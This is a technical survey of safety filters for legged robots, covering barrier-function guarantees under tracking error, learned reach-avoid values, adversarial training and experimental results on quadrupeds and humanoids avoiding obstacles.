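Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, proved that the full robot is safe if it tracks the safe velocity fast enough. Let h be the distance to the safety boundary and α the constant in the barrier condition. At the start, the robot's velocity differs from the safe velocity by e₀. Suppose the walking controller shrinks this tracking error exponentially, so that after t seconds it is at most e₀e^(−λt). The robot then stays in the safe set if λ is greater than α and the starting clearance satisfies

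h(0) ≥ e₀/(λ − α).

The proof extends the one for barrier functions. The safe velocity satisfies ḣ ≥ −αh, and the tracking error can make h fall faster by at most its own size, so the real robot satisfies

ḣ ≥ −αh − e₀e^(−λt).

Multiplying by e^(αt) and integrating from the start gives

e^(αt) h(t) ≥ h(0) − e₀(1 − e^(−(λ−α)t))/(λ − α).

The right-hand side never drops below h(0) − e₀/(λ − α), so h never becomes negative if the starting clearance is large enough. If λ is smaller than α, the filter lets the robot approach the boundary faster than the controller can correct its errors, and the proof fails for every starting clearance.

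Suppose the robot is walking at 1 metre per second when someone steps out of a doorway, and the filter commands a retreat at 0.5 metres per second. The robot's velocity initially differs from the commanded velocity by 1.5 metres per second.

| Walking controller | α | Starting clearance needed |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 5 per second | 2 | 0.5 m |
| λ = 5, after a delay of 0.1 s | 2 | 0.78 m |
| λ = 2.5 | 2 | 3 m |
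| λ = 2.5 | 1 | 1 m |

Halving the controller's response speed multiplies the clearance by six, because the formula depends on the difference between λ and α. In the second row, the error stays at its full size for a tenth of a second before shrinking.

A real walking robot never reaches zero error because its trunk speeds up and slows down within every stride. Molnar and colleagues cover this case with a corollary. A lasting error of 0.3 metres per second lets h fall to −0.3/α, so with α = 2 the engineer has to widen the safety margin by 0.15 metres. Lowering α to 1 helps a slow controller, as the last row shows, but it doubles this extra margin to 0.3 metres. It also makes a standing robot start backing away from a person approaching at 1.5 metres per second when the person is 1.5 metres from the boundary, instead of 0.75 metres.

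*Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) generalised the theorem to reduced-order models that are slightly wrong. The robot then stays in an enlarged safe set, whose size grows with the model's error and the remaining tracking error. The paper's filter also adds a fixed margin to the barrier condition. With λ = 5, α = 2 and a margin of 0.5 metres per second, the starting clearance in the doorway example drops from 0.5 to 0.14 metres, but the robot backs away from any stationary object within 0.25 metres of the boundary.

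### Nobody has proved λ for a learned walker

The constant λ describes how fast the robot closes in on a changing command, which is harder than settling at a fixed speed. Molnar and colleagues simulated a point mass whose acceleration equaled its velocity error, so λ would be 1 for a constant command. The point mass avoided two obstacles when α was 0.1 or 0.2 but violated the safety condition when α was 0.5 or 1, even though 0.5 is below the λ for a constant command.

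For a head-on approach, the discrepancy is easy to explain. If the controller's gain is K, the distance to the boundary follows

ḧ + Kḣ + Kαh = 0,

the equation of a damped spring, which overshoots zero whenever α is greater than K/4. With K = 1 the limit is 0.25, between the values that worked and those that failed. A controller that simply lags behind its command therefore has to respond at least four times as fast as α. For α = 2 that means a rate of 8 per second, or a time constant of an eighth of a second.

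Molnar and colleagues prove exponential tracking for a controller that uses an exact model of the robot. But that controller needs an independent motor for every degree of freedom, and a quadruped has 18 degrees of freedom and only 12 motors. In their experiment with a Unitree A1, a model-based walking controller tracked the safe velocity around obstacles whose positions the robot knew in advance. They set α to 0.2, which allows a robot 1 metre from the boundary to approach it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The experiment supports using the method for slow walking among fixed objects, but provides little evidence that it would work for a robot that has to jump out of the way.

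For a learned policy, an engineer can command sudden changes of velocity, record the response and fit a value of λ. That value is measured for the floors, battery levels and phases of the stride in the test, and it might not hold on a wet floor or when the robot has to reverse with the wrong feet on the ground.

For controllers that nobody can analyse, Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a very small α and raising it until the robot performs adequately. If the controller tracks exponentially, some small α will work. But collision-free runs do not show that the chosen value is small enough, or that any value is. In their drone simulation, α = 0.5 and 1 were safe and α = 2 was not. A real hopping robot under joystick control avoided its obstacles with α = 0.4.

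### Learning the error from the robot

A learned walking controller comes without a bound on its tracking error, so Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) estimate the error from data in *SHIELD*. This method, which is separate from the same group's CBF-RL, keeps the filter on while the robot walks. They recorded a real Unitree G1 humanoid walking for about six minutes under each of two controllers, Unitree's own and one they had trained. They then trained a neural network that uses the last four states and commands to predict the distribution of the difference between commanded and actual motion.

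The network has two uses. SHIELD first subtracts the expected error from the command, so if the robot tends to drift left, the command shifts right. It then applies a barrier condition to the average outcome:

expected h at the next step ≥ ρ × h now,

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and a larger ρ is stricter. The more the predicted error varies in the direction of the obstacle, the more clearance the filter requires.

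The guarantee concerns the probability P that the robot leaves the safe set at any of the next K steps. If the present value of h is h₀, then

P ≤ e^(c/δ) × (s/(s + cδ))^((s + cδ)/δ²), with c = ρᴷh₀ and s = Kσ².

The bound rests on three assumptions:

- The barrier condition on the expected value holds at every step.
- The variance of the next value of h never exceeds σ².
- The actual value of h never falls short of the expected value by more than δ.

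For h₀ = 0.5, K = 10, ρ = 0.99, σ = 0.03 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.5%. If σ is really 0.06, the bound rises to about 12%, so the guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of the spread, σ. Yang and colleagues take σ from the largest value in their recorded data. They derive δ from the longest step the robot takes, arguing that even a fall moves it only a limited distance. The robot recorded its training data without obstacles nearby, so the data may contain few of the abrupt reversals that an approaching person would cause.

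In the simulated test, K was ten steps of 10 milliseconds, so each bound covered a window of only a tenth of a second. The filter recalculates ρ for each new window, and the bounds add up. At 0.5% per window, the total reaches 100% after 20 seconds and no longer guarantees anything. To guarantee at most a 1% risk over one minute, the filter would have to keep the risk in each window below about 0.002%.

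In 100 simulated runs, the share of time steps spent outside the safe set was well below the chosen risk level. This result is encouraging, but that share is a more lenient measure than the probability of leaving the set at least once during a time window.

With a plain barrier filter, the real G1 either hit a fixed obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal, depending on the filter's setting. With SHIELD, it walked past the obstacle without contact. It also avoided pedestrians outdoors while a person controlled it with a joystick. The paper gives no success rate for these runs, and the theory covers only one obstacle at a time. SHIELD's barrier condition uses the obstacle's present position but not its velocity, so the guarantee accounts for the robot's errors but not the person's motion.

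### Simulating the policy along with the robot

A filter can also predict tracking error by running the walking policy in a simulator, as Shirwatkar and colleagues do in Shield-Loco. When the planned footholds would lead to a collision, the filter tries 512 alternative sequences. It first moves the footholds in each sequence to at least 8 cm from any obstacle, then simulates the policy carrying out the sequence with the full body. The prediction therefore includes missed footholds and swinging legs, as far as the simulator matches the real robot.

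In simulated clutter, this produced fewer contacts than a barrier function or HJ reachability applied to a simplified model of the robot. A more thorough search did not always improve safety, however. These averages over ten random seeds come from the version of the optimiser that deviated least from the original footholds:

| Rounds of search | Time per plan | Plans with a predicted violation | Time steps in contact with an obstacle |
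|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

With six rounds, the robot touched obstacles most, even though the plans looked safest. Shirwatkar and colleagues explain that the plans were out of date by the time they were ready. They consider this trade-off fundamental to filters that plan while the robot moves. Most contacts came from swinging legs and from extra steps the policy took between the planned footholds.

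All the obstacles in these measurements stood still. The longest search took 639 milliseconds, in which time a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers almost a metre and a ball at 4 metres per second covers 2.6 metres. Shield-Loco shows the robot avoiding a moving ball in one illustrated demonstration but gives no measured success rate. All runs on the real Go2 succeeded, with the optimiser running on an external computer connected by cable. The method relies on soft penalties and known obstacle positions, and Shirwatkar and colleagues state that it has no theoretical guarantee of safety.

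### Finding and predicting moving obstacles

Molnar and colleagues' theorem assumes that the safe set depends only on the robot's configuration, so it applies only to fixed obstacles. A filter that treats a walking person as a fixed object has a persistent error equal to the person's speed. With α = 2 and a person approaching at 1.5 metres per second, h can fall to −0.75 metres, a larger violation than most safety margins can absorb.

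*Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to safe sets that change over time and describes a system that computes its barrier from onboard lidar. The software marks the cells of a floor map where the lidar detects something, then computes a height for every free cell by solving Poisson's equation. The heights form a surface shaped like a membrane fixed at the edges of the obstacles and pushed up from below, so the height is zero at an obstacle and positive in free space. This height serves as h, and one function covers all the obstacles on the map.

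Two filters then act in series. A predictive filter plans a short sequence of velocities that stays close to the nominal command. A barrier-function filter adjusts the first of these velocities just before the robot carries it out. The predictive filter finds efficient manoeuvres such as sidesteps but updates slowly. The barrier-function filter reacts faster but tends to make the robot back directly away from the obstacle.

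Yamaguchi and colleagues rolled balls at a Go2 and at a G1 humanoid and compared the two filters with the combination. The table gives the avoidance success rates:

| Test | Predictive filter only | Barrier filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, one ball at 1 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Go2, one ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Go2, two balls at 1 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Go2, three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |
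| G1, one ball at 1.1 m/s | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The combination did at least as well as either filter alone in every test, but each test seems to have had few trials. Another baseline failed "all 10 trials", and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. The balls were also much slower than the 4 metres per second in the corridor requirement.

In the three-ball test with both filters, the smallest value of h averaged −0.018. If the theorem's assumptions had held, h would have stayed at zero or above. Several parts of the system could have violated those assumptions.

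The software predicts h by comparing two successive maps and assuming that h will keep changing at the same rate. Like a constant-velocity forecast, this prediction goes wrong when a person turns. Noise also causes errors because flicker in the map looks like motion. In a static scene, the false rate of change was about half as large with the full mapping method as with raw lidar detections (0.118 against 0.249).

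**Perception.** The raw detections covered 11% of the area a rolling ball occupied, and a standard map that builds up confidence over time covered 25%. Spreading each detection to neighbouring cells and ignoring brief dips in confidence raised coverage to 98%. A proof that uses the map doesn't apply to the remaining 2%, so the engineer has to allow for it with a margin.

This map treats a cell without detections as free once confidence from any earlier detections has faded. It therefore marks occluded space, such as the area behind a closed door, as free, and a person who walks behind a pillar gradually disappears from it. Treating the edge of the robot's view as a possible obstacle, as Bouraine and colleagues do, would preserve the guarantee.

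With a measurement delay of 0.1 seconds, a filter places a walking person 15 cm from their true position. The filter must allow clearance for this error in addition to the clearance needed for any delay in the legs. Waiting for several scans before accepting an obstacle reduces false alarms but increases the measurement delay.

### Commands that the robot cannot carry out

Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the barrier filter's failures partly to its model, which doesn't limit the robot's speed. When the filter commands a faster retreat than the robot can perform, the tracking error stops shrinking because the legs are already at their limit.

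*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (Molnar and Ames, 2023) uses a backup policy to keep the filter's commands within the robot's limits, as described for barrier functions in general. The example is a vehicle that moves at 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second and can turn only slowly. An ordinary barrier filter kept it away from an obstacle, but only by exceeding both speed limits. The filter with the backup policy, which turns away from the obstacle as fast as possible and leaves at top speed, stayed within the limits in simulation, including a test in which the obstacle swung from side to side at up to 0.1 metres per second.

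Molnar and Ames also give conditions under which the guarantee still holds for a full robot with tracking error, and demonstrate the method on a simulated quadruped walking around an obstacle. This backup policy only works against obstacles that move and turn more slowly than the robot. A Go2 limited to 1.5 metres per second could use the filter around people who walk more slowly than it does. Against a ball moving at 4 metres per second, no state satisfies the filter's final condition, which requires the robot to be moving away at least as fast as the obstacle approaches. A backup policy that sidesteps would suit this case better, but it would require a proof that the legs can carry it out.

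### UEREBot, a reflex policy with a shield

*UEREBot* combines most of these components on a real Go2, which walks to a goal while it dodges balls, people and sticks. Five modules produce the velocity command:

- A **planner** chooses a path 10 to 20 times a second, using a map of the terrain and fixed obstacles made in advance. It also predicts the motion of moving obstacles and rates the threat they pose, 50 times a second.
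- A **navigation policy** follows the path.
- A **reflex policy** based on REBot proposes an evasive velocity for the most threatening obstacle.
- A **blending network** mixes the two proposed velocities and gives the reflex more weight as the threat increases.
- A **shield**, a filter that uses control barrier functions, moves the blended command to the nearest one that satisfies its safety conditions.

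A separate walking controller turns the result into joint movements.

UEREBot's shield has one barrier for fixed obstacles and another for the single moving obstacle that the system considers most threatening. It predicts only one step ahead, and at 50 steps per second, a ball moving at 4 metres per second travels 8 cm in that time. The rule for picking the nearest safe command also assumes that a safe command exists. According to the paper's appendix, the shield mainly stops the robot from jumping into fixed objects while it dodges something else.

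The simulated results reflect this division of labour. Each number is the share of episodes, averaged over several runs:

| System | Reached the goal without hitting a fixed obstacle | Avoided every moving obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| UEREBot | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Without the shield | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Without obstacle prediction | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Switching between policies instead of blending | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
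| REASAN, the best of three other systems | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Removing the shield lowered avoidance of moving obstacles by 0.02, well within the spread between runs of 0.05 to 0.06. The reflex policy, which has no safety proof, therefore accounted for nearly all of the avoidance. Success at reaching the goal fell more, from 0.80 to 0.74. This drop is also about the size of the spread between runs (0.05 to 0.07), but it fits the recorded failures, in which the unshielded robot jumped into nearby objects.

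The blending network made more difference than the shield. When the system switched abruptly from navigation to reflex, the change of command often made the robot lose its balance, and it sometimes fell. A safety filter can cause the same problem if it makes a large correction at the last moment. The velocity-tracking theorem doesn't cover this problem, because it assumes that the walking controller keeps reducing its error whatever the filter commands.

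The tests on the real Go2 used only onboard sensors and an onboard computer. In 200 indoor and outdoor trials, the robot reached its goal without hitting a fixed obstacle in 75%, avoided all moving obstacles in 70% and did both in 64%. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the avoidance rate is about 63 to 76%. REBot, using obstacle positions from motion capture, avoided 56% of attacks, but the attacks differed, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The shield was on in the real Go2 trials, and without a comparison with it off, it is unclear how many collisions it prevented.

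*UEREBot* attributes the lower success rates on the real robot mainly to delay from the onboard computer, sensors that produced noisy estimates and sometimes lost sight of an obstacle, and uneven ground that increased the tracking error. Training had included some of these problems: delays of up to 60 milliseconds, errors of up to 5 cm in the obstacle's position and 0.2 metres per second in its velocity along each axis, and occasional missing measurements. The corridor requirement allows a delay of 100 milliseconds, longer than any used in training.

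That requirement also covers slippery floors, partly hidden obstacles, rapid changes of direction and repeated attacks from blind spots, none of which the trials included. The map of fixed obstacles predates each run, so the shield's barrier for those obstacles does not include a chair moved into the corridor afterwards.

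## Learning the safety test from simulation

A safety filter needs a test that separates safe commands from unsafe ones. This test can come from a formula, a grid or a predictive model, usually for a simplified version of the robot. Engineers can instead simulate the full robot many times, record when it fails, and train a neural network to predict failure from the robot's current state. The filter is still a separate module with an explicit test, but the theorem behind it applies to an exact function, which the network only approximates.

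*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a filter for a Unitree Go1 that runs at up to 3.1 metres per second. An agile policy, trained to reach a goal quickly without collisions, normally sets the 12 joint targets. If a second network predicts that the agile policy will fail, a backup policy takes over.

### The reach-avoid value

The second network estimates a reach-avoid value V for each state s. The definition uses a failure function ζ, which is positive if the robot is in collision, and a target function l, which is zero or negative if the robot has reached its goal. If the agile policy takes the robot from s to s′ in one time step, the value satisfies

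V(s) = max { ζ(s), min { l(s), V(s′) } }.

A negative value is good here, unlike in the convention used above for Hamilton–Jacobi (HJ) reachability. Suppose the robot is two steps from its goal, with l = 0.8 now, 0.3 after one step and −0.2 at the goal, and ζ = −1 throughout. At the goal, V is −0.2. One step earlier, V is max {−1, min {0.3, −0.2}} = −0.2. The same calculation gives −0.2 for the present state, so the run will succeed. If the robot instead hits something after the first step, ζ and V are both 1 there. The present value becomes max {−1, min {0.8, 1}} = 0.8, which indicates failure even if the robot later reaches the goal.

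HJ reachability computes the value under the best possible control. Agile But Safe learns the value under its agile policy only, so a positive value does not mean that a collision is inevitable. This policy-specific value is much easier to learn because the network needs only recordings of one policy, and training involves no search for the best action.

A training algorithm that applies this equation repeatedly to a rough estimate may never settle on the right answer. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor γ below 1. For a single policy, their equation becomes

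V(s) = γ max { ζ(s), min { l(s), V(s′) } } + (1 − γ) max { l(s), ζ(s) }.

One can read 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends immediately, in which case the robot succeeds only if it is already at the goal. Each update now shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the estimates converge. The change is also conservative, because the added term, max { l, ζ }, is never smaller than the term it partly replaces. The discounted value is therefore never below the true one, so if it is zero or negative, the true value is too.

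He et al. set the discount factor γ to 0.999999, so discounting excludes almost no safe states. This makes the convergence guarantee very weak, because in the worst case each update removes only a millionth of the error, so halving the error takes about 700,000 updates. Training on short episodes with known outcomes probably takes far fewer updates.

### Switching policies and choosing a velocity

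To train the value network, He and colleagues recorded 200,000 simulated episodes of the finished agile policy. The network receives 19 numbers: six for the trunk's linear and angular velocity, two for the position of the goal, and 11 for the distances to obstacles along rays in front of the robot. On the real robot, another network estimates those distances from a depth camera.

The agile policy keeps control while the estimated value is below −0.05. Otherwise, the system searches for a velocity command that brings the robot as close as possible to the goal over the next 0.05 seconds, on the condition that

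V(velocity, goal, rays) < −0.05.

The search scores a candidate velocity by substituting it for the robot's actual velocity in the network's input. The network then predicts whether the agile policy would succeed if the robot were already moving at that velocity. The search takes at most five steps of gradient descent, and the backup policy tracks the resulting velocity until the agile policy can safely resume.

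### Fewer collisions, more timeouts

He and colleagues compared this system with the agile policy alone and with PPO-Lagrangian, the constrained learning algorithm that adjusts its collision penalty during training. The simulated robot had to cross an area of 5.5 by 4 metres with eight fixed obstacles, which was denser than most of the training scenes. The figures are averages over three training runs, each with 10,000 test episodes:

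| | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Agile policy with filter and backup | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The filter mostly turned collisions into timeouts. Collisions fell by 16 percentage points and timeouts rose by 14, while the success rate barely changed. Around fixed obstacles, a timeout is better than a collision, but a robot that stalls in the path of a ball still gets hit.

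Slower running does not explain the drop in collisions. An agile policy trained with half the usual reward for speed averaged 2.04 metres per second and collided in 15.5% of episodes, while the filtered system was slightly faster and collided about a third as often. Adding the filter to the PPO-Lagrangian policy cut its collision rate from 9.1% to 2.8%, but also lowered its success rate from 77.4% to 70.5%.

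The real Go1 succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of three test sites. Its one collision in a dim corridor happened because the ray network failed to detect an object.

### From the exact value to the running robot

If the exact value is zero or negative and the model is right, the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision. This guarantee does not hold on the real robot, for several reasons.

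The first is the observation. Its 19 inputs leave out the joints and feet, so two states with the same trunk velocity get the same value even if only one has a foot in the right place for a turn. The rays cover only the 90 degrees in front of the robot, so they don't detect an object coming from behind. They are 9 degrees apart, which is 47 cm at 3 metres, so a person's leg can fit between two of them.

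The network also learns from samples, by minimising its average squared error over the recorded states. This average can be small even when the errors in rare states are large. All the recordings come from the agile policy, so the states that the backup policy puts the robot in may be among the rare ones.

The labels also matter a great deal. The theory requires ζ to change gradually, but collisions are binary, so the raw signal jumps from −1 to 1. He and colleagues therefore relabelled the last ten time steps before each collision with values that climb from −0.8 to 1. Without this smoothing, collisions rose from 5.7% to 14.7%, which removed more than half of the filter's benefit, and the network no longer marked the danger at the sides of obstacles. The success rate was slightly higher without smoothing (81.7%), so comparing success rates alone could lead to choosing the more dangerous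 version.

He and colleagues chose the threshold of −0.05 by hand to allow for learning errors. Thresholds from −0.001 to −0.1 gave collision rates between 4.3% and 5.8%, which they take as a sign of robustness. This small variation may also mean that the remaining collisions come from errors much larger than the margin, or from the backup policy. If so, a slightly stricter threshold would not prevent them.

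The search assumes that the backup policy reaches the new velocity almost at once. A robot that slows from 3 to 1 metre per second at 5 metres per second squared travels 0.8 metres while braking, but the network evaluated the lower speed at the point where braking began. Nobody has bounded this tracking error.

Finally, the training data contain only fixed obstacles, and the network receives no obstacle velocities. He and colleagues showed the real robot dodging people and a pushchair, but they warn that it may collide with anything that moves faster than the backup policy can. They trained that policy on sideways commands of up to 0.3 metres per second. A half-metre sidestep at this speed takes 1.7 seconds, during which a ball at 4 metres per second travels 6.7 metres. This is consistent with Agile But Safe's poor results in REBot's simulated tests.

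### Exact values for a simpler robot

The value network in Agile But Safe works for only one agile policy, so a new policy needs a new network. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) removes this dependence by training on a simplified robot model instead. The model is a car with a position, a heading, a forward speed of up to 2 metres per second and a limited turning rate. A bounded disturbance represents everything the model leaves out, including the tracking error of whichever walking policy is in use.

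Because the problem has only three dimensions, a grid solver can compute the HJ value exactly, up to the resolution of the grid. But the solver needed about two seconds per scene on a graphics card, too long for a robot that has to update its filter many times a second. Lin and colleagues therefore solved 1,100 random scenes in advance and trained a network on 1,000 of them to reproduce the values from a lidar scan, the car's state and the size of the disturbance. The network's output can be compared with the solver's.

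They used the other 100 scenes to measure the network's errors with conformal prediction, a statistical method. From ten million sampled states, they concluded that the network overestimates the true value by more than 0.49 metres in at most 1% of cases. The probability that an unlucky sample made this conclusion wrong is at most 10⁻¹². The filter therefore treats any value below 0.49 metres as unsafe. Reducing the 1% to 0.1% would require a margin of 0.99 metres.

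This theorem concerns the network's error on those 100 simulated scenes. The sampling confidence is extremely high but does not extend to other kinds of scene, and Lin and colleagues say the guarantee cannot simply carry over to the real world. Also, 1% of states is not the same as 1% of runs, because a robot passes through hundreds of states a minute.

During operation, the filter compares the robot's motion over the last two seconds with the car model's prediction and adjusts the disturbance bound to match. On a slippery floor, the bound grows and the filter intervenes earlier. But the bound grows only after the robot has begun to slip, so the robot may collide before the filter adapts.

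Lin and colleagues tested the filter on a real Go1 with five different controllers, in a maze of fixed obstacles. They ran ten trials per controller on a normal floor and ten with an oil-soaked tarpaulin before the first obstacle:

| | Collisions, normal floor | Collisions, slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Five controllers, no filter | 31 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Same controllers, filter of Lin and colleagues | 1 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
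| Agile policy with the filter of He and colleagues | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

This is good evidence that one filter can protect several controllers, but the protection slows the robot. In simulated tests with the same agile policy, the new filter intervened 59% of the time, and the robot averaged 1.22 metres per second and collided in 9 of 100 trials. With the Agile But Safe filter, which intervened 3% of the time, the robot averaged 2.03 metres per second and collided in 20. When the new filter ran without its 0.49-metre margin, the robot collided in 19 trials, so the margin accounts for most of the reduction in collisions relative to Agile But Safe. Without the disturbance estimate, it collided in 35, more than the 25 with no filter.

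The margin was too large for narrow corridors, so Lin and colleagues used the network without its correction there and discarded all lidar readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. As a result, the statistical bound no longer applied in the corridors, and the robot could not detect a person approaching from the side. The car model also cannot reverse or sidestep, and its values assume fixed obstacles. The real robot slowed and turned when somebody suddenly put a box in front of it, but this was a demonstration without a success rate.

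### A shield with no explicit test

*REASAN* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses "safety shield" for a different kind of component. Its shield is a policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that takes a velocity command and 180 ray distances and returns another velocity command. It computes no value and has no threshold. A navigation policy supplies the shield's input commands, and a walking policy carries out the commands it returns.

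The shield earns up to 7 points per time step for following the command it receives and loses 100 for each body part in contact with an obstacle. Deviating from the command by 0.5 metres per second loses it about 2.5 points per step. Without discounting, 40 steps of such a detour lose as many points as one body part touching an obstacle for one step. The shield therefore trades safety against following the command, as any policy with a collision penalty does, and nothing in its design guarantees a safe output.

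Unlike the two value networks above, REASAN trains with moving obstacles. Its reward penalises velocities that would soon lead to a collision, taking the obstacle's own velocity into account. On the real robot, another network estimates the ray distances from the last 15 lidar frames, and it is trained with twice the penalty for overestimates as for underestimates. Its estimates extend only to 3 metres, which a ball at 4 metres per second covers in 0.75 seconds. In the simulated comparison in *UEREBot*, REASAN performed better with fixed obstacles than with moving ones.

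In REASAN's training, each obstacle takes the robot's current position as its target and doesn't update that target until it gets there. Yuan and colleagues designed it this way to keep the task learnable. A person or a ball that keeps correcting its course would be harder to avoid than any obstacle in training.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training replaces scripted disturbances with a second network that learns to make the robot fail. The value then follows the same game as in HJ reachability. With positive values for success again, g as the safety margin and l now positive at the target, it satisfies

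V(x) = min { g(x), max { l(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) } },

where f gives the next state for a command u and a disturbance d. A grid cannot store this function for a quadruped, so networks estimate the value, the best command and the worst disturbance.

ISAACS, by Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), trains a controller and a disturbance together in this way. Gameplay filters, from the same research group, use the trained disturbance during operation. Oh and colleagues describe them as predictive filters based on simulated runs under disturbance. Such a simulation shows whether the robot withstands the disturbance that the network produces, but a stronger disturbance may exist.

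Two networks that train against each other can also cycle without converging. *MAGICS* addresses this by having the disturbance learn faster than the controller, while the network that estimates the value learns more slowly, with updates that account for how both will respond. Under its theorem, training converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one and the learning rates meet certain conditions. At this equilibrium, neither side gains from a small change to its network.

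The theorem is about the networks' parameters during training. It does not show that the resulting controller keeps a robot safe or withstands a very different disturbance. Two experiments tested balance rather than collision avoidance. In the first, on a simulated pendulum, the *MAGICS* controller won 78.8% of its games against the disturbance it had trained with, compared with 53.0% for a controller and disturbance from ordinary adversarial training. Some of its losses may have begun in positions that no controller could win. In the second, a person pulled a real quadruped with a rope from different angles. The *MAGICS* controller withstood the pulls, while the baseline failed under weaker ones.

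To turn such values into a smooth filter, *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) trains a network Q that scores a state, a command and a disturbance together. The filter can then evaluate a proposed command directly, without equations for the robot's motion. It accepts a command u if

min_d Q(x, u, d) ≥ βV(x),

where β is, in the simplest case, a constant between 0 and 1. This is a barrier condition in discrete time, since it lets the value fall only by a limited fraction per step. Two filters published in September 2026 build on this method.

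### Crossing a gap and staying safe

A reach-avoid value depends only on what happens until the robot reaches its target, so a fall just afterwards does not affect it. This is a serious omission for a robot that has to jump out of a ball's path. The strict reach-avoid-stay filter of Oh and colleagues requires the robot to reach the target safely and then stay there safely forever. They tested it on a Go2 jumping a 25 cm gap.

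They divide the problem into two stages. The first finds the part of the target in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, which here means a stable stance on the far side. The second finds the states from which the robot can reach that part without first failing or landing badly. Each stage yields a value function, and the filter switches from the second to the first when the robot lands. The three filters in this comparison differ only in their objective, and each ran in 1,000 simulated episodes:

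| Objective of the filter | Crossed the gap | Crossed, landed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach the far side without failure | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach the far side and stay safe | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The theorem covers only exact values. It guarantees that success remains possible, but not that the robot will jump. If the robot reaches the safe part of the target, it stays there, but a robot that remained on the near side forever would also satisfy the theorem.

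The filter that ran on the robot uses networks to approximate the exact values and another network to estimate the worst disturbance. In the simulated tests, a disturbance network trained by the same procedure as the one in the filter's check pushed the robot. The 86.9% rate therefore applies to roughly the attack that the filter checks against, and a differently trained adversary might succeed more often. The real Go2 jumped the gap and landed safely, but Oh and colleagues give no success rate for the hardware.

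The jumping task had no moving obstacles, but in a second test, a simulated racing car had to overtake other cars and keep its lead. With the new filter, the car completed 98.0% of 1,000 races without a collision and overtook 9.6 opponents per race. With a filter that only avoided failure, it was just as safe but overtook one opponent per race. However, the opponents all used the same planner as the car, and the simulation contained no disturbances, so the result is weak evidence of how the filter would perform around a person who moves unpredictably.

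### Playing against a human opponent

Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Turning Safety into Competence*, 2026) tested a learned filter against an opponent that tries to outmanoeuvre the robot. Two simulated Go2 robots play on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first train the filter against a worst-case opponent with the MAGICS algorithm. They then train the playing policy with the filter switched on, and keep the same filter in the matches.

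The theorem is about how well the players compete. It assumes perfect filters, which always return a safe action and never alter one that is already safe. If two strategies are in equilibrium in the filtered game, neither player could do better in the original game by switching to another safe strategy. The theorem therefore assumes safety, and the learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

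The learned approximation does not prevent every violation. The robot avoided any violation in 90.0% of the simulated games, and in 87.9% of those in a variant where one robot attacks and the other defends. A real Go2 was then tested against a person, with tracking devices on both. The robot completed eight of ten trials without a violation as attacker and nine of ten as defender. The person's top speed averaged 2.1 to 2.4 metres per second, faster than the corridor requirement allows for. But with eight successes in ten trials, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 44% and 97%. Violations also include falls and steps off the field, so these figures do not measure avoidance alone.

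Wu and colleagues also added the filter to policies that had trained without it. In the game with equal roles, this raised the share of games without a violation by up to 22 percentage points. In the attack and defence game, one of these policies did not benefit (69.7% without the filter, 69.1% with it). Wu and colleagues say such policies play poorly because they repeatedly propose unsafe actions, so the filter has to intervene often. A single filter for every controller, as Lin and colleagues propose, may therefore work less well for whole-body play at close quarters than for steering a robot past fixed obstacles. Conversely, in CBF-RL, a policy trained with only a filter did badly once the filter was removed. An engineer who plans to use a filter should probably train the policy with it and leave it on.

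### Does scale make up for the missing proof?

Learned tests can be applied to systems too large for exact ones. Grid-based HJ methods cannot handle a quadruped's full state, but Oh and colleagues used a learned test to filter the joint targets of a robot with 36 state dimensions. Filtering joint targets can also prevent a fall or a bad landing, which a proof that models the robot as a disc does not address. The measured improvements are also large, especially on the real Go1, where collisions fell from 31 to one.

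A network trained to imitate a certificate may not be a valid certificate. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (Kim, Sharpless and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned barrier functions often violate the conditions of the barrier theorem, especially when the robot's commands have limits. In a nine-dimensional simulation of three cars that must avoid one another, a popular type of learned barrier wrongly classified the situation as safe in 28 to 31% of tests. The paper's own network, trained to satisfy the HJ equation, did so in 0.8 to 2.2%. A conformal correction reduced these errors to zero in the tests, but the network then wrongly classified 7 to 16% of situations as unsafe.

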